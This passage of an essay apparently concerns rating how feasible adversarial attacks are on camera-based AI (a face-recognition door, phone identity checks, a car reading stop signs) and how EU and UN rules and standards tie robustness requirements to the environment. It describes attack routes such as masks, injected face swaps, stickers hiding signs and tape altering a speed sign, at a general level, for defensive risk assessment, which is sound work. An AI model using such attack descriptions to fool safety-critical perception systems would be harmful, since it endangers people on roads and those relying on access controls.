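In an example from *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020), a threat with major safety impact and high feasibility has a risk value of 4. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) recommends penetration tests, in which testers attempt the attack themselves, for combinations such as severe impact with low feasibility (risk value 3).

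### A door, a phone and a car on one scale

The scores below are illustrative and apply a standard for cars to a door and a phone. They include no points for knowledge because we assume the attacker can find out how the system works. We also assume the door's software detects photographs and screens, so an intruder needs a realistic mask of an employee.

| Setting and route | Time | Expertise | Opportunity | Equipment | Total and feasibility | Impact | Risk |
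|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company door with a guard: mask | 4 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 24, low | Major | 2 |
| Same door without a guard: mask | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 12, high | Major | 4 |
| Identity check on the user's phone: injected face swap | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4, high | Moderate | 3 |
| Same check at a staffed counter: mask | 4 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 24, low | Moderate | 2 |
| Public road: stickers that hide a stop sign | 4 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 15, medium | Severe | 4 |
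| Public road: knocked-over stop sign | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, high | Severe | 5 |
| Fenced port: stickers that hide a stop sign | 4 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 24, low | Severe | 3 |

The guard at the door adds 12 points to the difficulty of the attack. Nine are for opportunity, because the intruder has to wear the mask in front of the guard. The other three are for expertise, because a mask that fools a person has to be better than one that only fools software. If the company leaves the door unguarded at night, the attack's feasibility rises from low to high, even though the camera, lamp and model stay the same.

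On the phone, the attacker can practise unobserved for as long as they like. If the app started checking that the video comes from a real camera, the attack would take an expert up to a month. The total would rise to 10, but feasibility would still be high. If the user has to come to a counter, the operator controls the camera and the cable, so the attacker has to go back to wearing a mask in front of staff. The impact is rated moderate for a single false identity. An attacker who repeated the fraud with 1,000 identities would cause major damage, which would raise the risk from 3 to 4.

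The rating for stickers on a public road agrees with Pavlitska and colleagues, who rate crafted objects and stickers as medium feasibility and high risk. They acknowledge that they based their ratings on their own judgement, without incident data. The score also assumes that the sticker works on the target car, which was rare in the rooftop tests.

Moving the vehicle to a fenced port makes the attack much less feasible and changes its rating by nine points, since outsiders first have to get in. The port may have the same fog, rain and glare as the road outside, but the range of weather hardly affects this rating, even though it makes the car's ordinary task so difficult.

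On public roads, the threat rating depends on how easily someone can knock over a stop sign, as long as the car relies on seeing the sign. If the car also stops at every stop sign recorded on its map, knocking down or hiding a recorded sign achieves much less. The developer would then have to examine other attacks, such as putting up false signs.

The road has the highest risk value in the table, as the common argument predicts, but mainly because a missed stop sign can kill someone. The model that is easiest to attack is the one on the phone, which receives fairly uniform pictures.

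### How stable the ratings are

The same attack on the same system can receive any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on who attempts it. Breier and Hou rated an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a chip while it checks its startup software or an update. For the first person to attempt it, who has to work out where and when to apply the pulse, the total is 27 points and feasibility is very low. For someone who repeats a published attack on their own car, the total is 11 and feasibility is high. Feasibility is medium for a workshop and low for a stranger.

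The stickers' score of 15 in the table has a similar problem, because it includes the work of finding a design that fools the car. If someone publishes a working design, another person needs only a printer and a moment at the roadside, and the score falls to 1, the same as for knocking the sign down. Because vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, Breier and Hou recommend rating most attacks for someone who copies a published one. A carmaker can replace its model with an update, which may make the published stickers useless, but it has to test whether they still work.

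Secrecy can also produce a misleadingly good rating. If the carmaker counted its model as strictly confidential, the total for the stickers would rise from 15 to 26, which would lower feasibility from medium to very low and the risk from 4 to 2. If the model then leaked, these ratings would immediately return to their earlier values.

Berghoff and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. They recommend assuming that the attacker knows even which defence the system uses. Breier and Hou give points for secrecy only if there is evidence that an attacker needs the information and cannot extract it from a unit bought on the market. The principle is harder to satisfy with a learned model because it has no real equivalent of a key. Its parameters come closest, but attacks that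 transfer from another model don't require them.

In *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to consider carefully what they publish, because details of a model's design and training data help attackers. It also warns that many such details are already public, and that a model built on a freely available one is particularly vulnerable to attacks developed on a copy of the original. An operator can act on both points by keeping the details private but testing the system as if they had leaked.

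The feasibility rating also depends on which version of the attack-potential scale is used. The method comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a general standard for evaluating IT security. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) gives 10 points for an attack that takes up to six months, whereas the car standard's example values give 17. If an expert needed four months to find a working sticker, the total would be 21 (low feasibility) with the paper's values and 28 (very low) with the car standard's.

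Breier and Hou also cite industry critics who found that analysts interpret the window of opportunity very differently. This seriously weakens the comparison above, because opportunity accounts for most of the difference between the guarded and unguarded settings. Analysts should therefore state who they think could reach the sensor, for how long, and who would be watching, instead of giving only a number.

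The standard's other two example methods are even less suitable for attacks through a camera. One considers only how the attacker reaches the system, and rates every attack that requires physical access as very low. The other uses part of CVSS, a common system for scoring software vulnerabilities:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V depends on how the attacker reaches the system, C on the complexity of the attack, P on the access rights needed and U on whether a user has to act. For a physical attack, V is 0.20 and the other three numbers multiply to at most 0.556, so E is at most 0.91. Any value up to 1.05 counts as very low feasibility. If analysts classed holding a photograph in front of the door's camera as a physical attack, they would have to rate its feasibility very low even if it opened the door every time.

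### When to leave adversarial robustness out

None of the five factors covers whether anyone wants to carry out the attack. A developer who thinks nobody does may prefer to leave adversarial robustness out altogether. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) leave it out when considering the software that a driverless regional train uses to mark which parts of a camera image show the track.

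The train runs in an open environment, so the software has to withstand sensor noise, poor light, bad weather, dust and droplets on the lens, and a partly hidden track. The developers also have to search for conditions nobody has thought of. But Schnitzer and colleagues require no robustness against adversarial attacks because, according to the project's risk analysis, the likelihood that someone would create adversarial examples to hijack the system is "negligibly small". They add that researchers still dispute the benefit of testing and training against such attacks. A team with expertise in safety, AI and railways has to approve the argument.

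If that judgement is right, the train is a counterexample to the common argument, since its environment is highly uncertain but the threat from adversarial examples is small. The judgement is plausible because rails limit where a train can go, whatever its camera reports, and someone who only wants to stop it can block the track. But Schnitzer and colleagues give no figures for the likelihood of an attack. In the standard's matrix, an attack with severe impact has a risk value of 2 even if its feasibility is very low.

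Treating an attack as a rare event is also a problem because an intelligent attacker, unlike fog, can react to engineers' estimates of how often such events occur. If people learn that a train has no protection against a certain pattern, attacks may become more frequent, and twenty years without one would then be poor evidence about the next year.

Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, sets out a separate view in their paper. In most cases, he considers it too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. Developers should instead approximate the conditions in which the system will operate and balance ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack. A robust model is worth its lower ordinary accuracy if the share of inputs that come from attackers exceeds

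q = L / (L + k × G)

where L is the accuracy lost on ordinary inputs, G is the accuracy gained on attacked ones, and k is the cost of an error under attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error.

In Bunzel's figures for small photographs, the most robust model is 5.9 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than the best ordinary model, but it correctly classifies 75.3% of attacked images. If the ordinary model misclassifies every attacked image and all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is the better choice once more than 5.9 / 81.2, or about 7.3%, of images are attacked. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce an example with other models in which this threshold is 7.1%.

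At a door with 2,000 attempts a day, a threshold of 7.3% would mean 146 attacks a day, far more than any company would expect. But errors don't all cost the same. In the earlier example, admitting a stranger cost $50,000 and calling the guard cost $5, so k is 10,000. That lowers the threshold to about 0.0008% of attempts, or one attack every 64 days. Faces at a door differ from small photographs, so the real threshold would not be the same, but the example shows how strongly the threshold depends on the cost of an error.

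The objection about intelligent attackers still applies to the formula, because q may depend on the developer's choice. A door with a known weakness attracts people who would otherwise have left it alone, and a more robust door may send them elsewhere. Developers can use the formula to work out how many attacks would justify a defence, but they shouldn't treat last year's count as a forecast.

The case for leaving out adversarial robustness is strongest when it rests on facts that an attacker can't easily change. For example, a warehouse robot may work where almost no outsiders can alter what its camera sees. An error may do too little harm to justify preventing it. Or an attacker may have an easier way to cause the same damage, one that nobody can block. It is a much weaker argument that no attacker has shown interest so far. The National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to choose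 defences in proportion to the risk and the consequences of a successful attack.

A good argument for dismissing a threat can become outdated. In Breier and Hou's method, analysts may argue without further evidence that certain attacks on a chip don't matter, but they have to record their assumptions. They reopen the decision if the design changes, a new kind of attacker becomes relevant or someone publishes an attack on a similar component. A railway could do the same and reconsider if, for example, researchers fooled another train's track detector with a printed pattern.

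### What real attackers have done

In 2021, Dede and colleagues wrote that knowledge of attacks on the AI in driverless cars came only from theory and experiments in laboratories and other controlled environments. Researchers carried out the attacks on real driving systems that the paper describes. In one, they used black tape to lengthen the middle line of the 3 on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla read the limit as 85. In another, they used a drone to project a false traffic sign, which a commercial driver assistance system accepted as real.

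Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on car components. Seven involved a debugging, programming, startup, diagnostic or update function, while only four included an attack on a cryptographic computation. Ten studies are a small sample, and these attackers were researchers too. Still, they were free to choose their method and often went through functions that manufacturers or workshops use, as we would expect if attackers take the easiest route.

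Attackers with a regular financial motive behave similarly. Gilmer and colleagues point to spammers, who compose images from scratch to get past filters, and to people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches. The streamers crop the picture or film a television screen to escape automatic detection. Their viewers can see the change but don't mind, so the streamers have no reason to make it invisible.

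The Flock roadside cameras provide a more recent comparison. A security researcher and a car channel demonstrated the computed pattern on the Toyota, whereas the protester with the rake needed neither a computer nor access to a similar model.

Much less is public about attacks on phone identity checks, and the lack of public cases is harder to interpret than it is for road signs. After a successful face swap, the account looks like any other, so the operator may never learn of the attack. A sticker used to attack a road sign stays on the sign, where the police or a road crew can find it after a crash.

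## How laws and standards tie requirements to the environment

A developer who has assessed the threat still has to decide how much robustness is enough. The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, addresses this in Article 15, but that article hardly applies to the door or the car. Most of the detailed requirements come from technical standards and sector-specific rules.

### What Article 15 requires

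The European Commission's *Article 15* requires systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their lifetime. Providers must state the accuracy level in the instructions for use.

The robustness requirements mainly concern accidental errors. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Providers may achieve this with backup or fail-safe plans, which can include calling a guard. If the system keeps learning in use, they must also deal with feedback loops. For example, if the door updated an employee's stored embedding after every match, a single false match with a stranger would move the embedding slightly towards the stranger's face and make it easier for the stranger to get in the next time.

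The cybersecurity requirements state that the system must resist outsiders who exploit its vulnerabilities to change its outputs or performance. "Where appropriate", providers must take measures against adversarial examples, manipulated training data and several other threats.

The article contains no thresholds, because it has to cover very different systems. A false match rate of 1 in 10,000 may be appropriate for a door with badges but not for one that compares each stranger with 500 employees. The words "where appropriate" also allow the argument made by the regional train's developers that adversarial examples were too unlikely to matter.

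"As resilient as possible" can't simply mean the model that best resists attacks, because such models tend to make more errors on ordinary inputs. So a provider has to justify how it balances resilience against accuracy, and the right balance depends on the environment.

### How far the Act reaches the door and the car

The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes remote biometric identification. The entry, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. The door does this when employees tap a badge. An explanatory passage of the Act, quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives "security access to premises" as one purpose of this kind of check.

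Without badges, the door identifies people, so the exception for verification doesn't clearly cover it. The door is probably still outside the category because the identification isn't remote. In the European Commission's *Biometrics*, a list of examples, identification counts as remote only if people don't actively take part. The list excludes systems that control access to secure areas in company offices. It also excludes a stadium camera that looks for banned visitors, because people have to step in front of it to get in. Logging in to a bank account is out of scope too, so many identity checks on phones probably are.

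The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Commission's draft guidelines on classification are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The biometric category reflects a concern about identifying people without their involvement, rather than the damage an intruder could do. The Commission's examples include software that finds public figures in a broadcaster's archive, but exclude face recognition that admits staff to critical electricity infrastructure. Article 15 therefore applies to the archive software, but not to the staff access system unless another category covers it.

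For a different reason, Article 15 mostly does not apply to cars. In the EU, an authority has to approve each type of car before the manufacturer can sell it, and the Act leaves most requirements for cars to the laws on type approval. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, lists the few articles that apply directly to this group of products, and Article 15 is not among them. The sector laws are to add corresponding requirements "in due course". Until then, EU countries may let manufacturers test these products in real conditions against the Act's requirements.

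The amendment also moved machinery into this group, which probably affects the warehouse robot. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Later dates and older systems

The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Parliament and Council cite the late arrival of technical standards as one reason.

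A high-risk system already on the market before these dates has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The exemption therefore depends on the design, not the environment. If an operator moved an unchanged camera system from a guarded lobby to an unguarded street, attacks could become much more feasible, but the move alone would not end the exemption. The same would be true if someone published an attack on the system.

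### General standards or standards for each sector

Harmonised standards are technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to comply with a law. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. Such standards could therefore clarify what "appropriate" means in practice.

Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards will be too vague to tie robustness requirements to the environment. They compare two video systems. A filter for children should block some harmless videos rather than let a harmful one through, while a shoplifting detector may raise false alarms if it catches most thieves. Neither developer could learn which errors matter from a general instruction to keep performance stable. Such an instruction also lets providers choose an easy test. The maker of a door system could test it with random noise and report that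 it is robust without checking whether a photograph would fool it.

Under one proposal, general standards would define the terms and principles, and standards for each sector would list the changes that a system in that sector must withstand, along with the causes and remedies of those changes. The European standards bodies would also maintain a collection of recommended tests and methods, indicating which benchmarks suit which kinds of system. Providers could add their own experience to the collection between official revisions.

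Tamponi and colleagues report that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre instead wants a small number of general requirements, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. The Centre also expects the general requirements to be clear and prescriptive enough to apply to specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that one standard can be both general and sufficiently prescriptive, but they concede that general standards may be more efficient to develop and maintain.

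General rules would also let a company that sells the same face recognition software to offices, banks and airports follow a single set. Sector standards take time and experts to write, and even the general standards are late. Environments also vary within a sector. "Access control" includes both a guarded door and an unobserved phone, and the earlier ratings of attack feasibility were low for the door and high for the phone. A general rule that makes providers describe who can reach the sensor might therefore be more useful than a detailed standard for all biometric systems.

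The layered approach seems better for choosing tests, as long as the lower layers distinguish between environments, not just industries. The Digital Omnibus takes a small step in this direction by requiring the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and the rules for their product together.

### Where the European standards stand

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for the standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. By then, they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

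To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the consultation on its draft is positive. They will address any comments in the next version, so the first version may still contain a weak test that a national expert pointed out.

CEN and CENELEC sent the draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282 (2026), out for consultation in May 2026, and iTeh's *prEN 18282* (2026) lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date. Even after publication, the standard will not create a presumption of compliance until the EU lists it in its Official Journal.

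The draft has providers determine the system's "operating and deployment circumstances" before they identify vulnerabilities, threats and risks. For adversarial examples, it has separate clauses on preventing, detecting and responding to attacks, and on what testers should assume the attacker knows. In its summary, DIN, the German standards institute, promises objective criteria but also repeats Article 15's phrase "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and it is not yet clear how specific the criteria will be.

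It is less clear which standard will cover robustness. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists robustness and cybersecurity as separate subjects for standards. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, calls the second part of a planned standard "Accuracy and robustness". The entry describes general requirements and a method for adapting them to particular fields, which is close to what Tamponi and colleagues want. But Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July overview from Luxembourg, calls the second part "Transparency" and names no separate European standard for robustness. The overview covers only major projects, so the robustness material may have moved elsewhere.

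### Rules for phones and cars

Sector rules make more specific assumptions about the environment. NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, cover online services but not entry to buildings. Because users may hold the camera themselves with nobody watching during a remote identity check, the guidelines require the service to check for a live person and for signs of forged or injected video.

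The guidelines also require services to assess their biometric software in conditions similar to actual use, including on the devices that users are likely to have. A test with one phone in a bright office would not be enough. To log in with their face, users also need a physical authenticator, such as a registered phone, which plays the same role as a badge at the door.

UN Regulation 155 deals with attacks on cars and has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. It requires manufacturers to have procedures for managing cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, and they can use ISO/SAE 21434 to organise this work. Before a vehicle type is approved, the manufacturer has to assess the risks to it and test whether its security measures work. After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor attacks and report to the authority at least once a year.

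The regulation covers attacks through wireless connections, software updates, ports or the car's hardware. Its list of threats includes manipulating what a sensor measures, with the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. A sticker on a stop sign changes neither the car nor its sensors, so it doesn't fit the list well. But manufacturers must also consider other relevant risks, and a careful manufacturer would include stickers among them.

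UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a barrier separates oncoming traffic. It first allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The system must detect when conditions such as fog shorten its sensors' range, and it can then slow down or return control to the driver. The regulation refers to Regulation 155 for cybersecurity.

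| Rule | Assumed environment | What the provider has to test or show |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | None in particular; the provider has to determine it | An "appropriate" level, without a fixed test |
| NIST guidelines, remote checks | The user's own device, possibly with nobody watching | Matching errors, detection of false faces and forged video, performance in realistic conditions |
| UN Regulation 155 | Attackers who can reach the car's connections, software or hardware | A risk assessment and tests of the security measures |
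| UN Regulation 157 | A separated road without pedestrians, and a driver who can take over | Detection range, collision avoidance and handover to the driver |

The US doesn't apply these UN regulations, so they don't govern Waymo's taxis in California. Regulation 157 wouldn't suit the taxis anyway, because they have no driver. The UN has been working on broader rules for automated driving systems that combine audits, track and road tests, and monitoring of systems in use.

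### Writing the assumptions down

These rules all assume things about the environment that can stop being true after a system has passed its tests. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how developers can record these assumptions in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

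Developers first describe the environment in writing, then derive the model's requirements from that description. In one example, a car 50 metres from a crossing has to locate the pedestrians on or near it. The model must therefore draw a box around each pedestrian that is no more than 10% wider or taller than the smallest box that contains the whole person. If that smallest box measures 20 by 60 pixels, the model's box may measure at most 22 by 66.

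The environment includes people and procedures. Hawkins and colleagues mention that models predicting deaths among Covid-19 patients in intensive care were highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which varied with demand and capacity. A person who supervises a system can reduce what the model has to achieve, but the developers have to allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. For example, a guard may not look closely at the next face after seeing the door make 10,000 correct decisions.

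In the deployment stage, AMLAS requires developers to monitor the key assumptions while the system is in use, and to plan what happens if one fails. A failed assumption is also a reason to reassess the system, because the original evidence no longer describes the system's situation. Developers may have to collect new data, retrain the model or change the requirements.

"Good lighting" would be such an assumption at the door, but the company has to make it specific enough to check. The entries below are invented.

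| Assumption | How the company checks it | What it does after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| At least 300 lux where people stand | Light sensor | The guard checks badges until someone repairs the lamp, and the company retests the system if the change is permanent |
| A guard watches the entrance | Duty log | The door requires a badge and a PIN, and the company reassesses the risk from masks |
| No more than 500 people on the staff list | Automatic count | The company recalculates the chance of a false match |
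| No known attack works on this software | Notices from the vendor and researchers | The company tries the attack on the complete system |

Even a harmless change, such as a longer staff list, can matter. If a merger raised the number of employees from 500 to 2,000, the chance that a door without badges falsely matches a stranger would rise from about 5% to about 18% (1 − 0.9999^2000), with the same camera, lamp and model.

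Some breaches are easy to notice in the door's own records. At the rates Howard and colleagues estimated, low light would raise rejections from 28 to about 108 in 2,000 attempts a day, and employees would complain. But an intruder with a good mask would add only one ordinary-looking admission to the log. To check whether its assumptions about attackers still hold, the company has to try photographs and masks on its own door and compare the log with other records, such as a list of employees on holiday.
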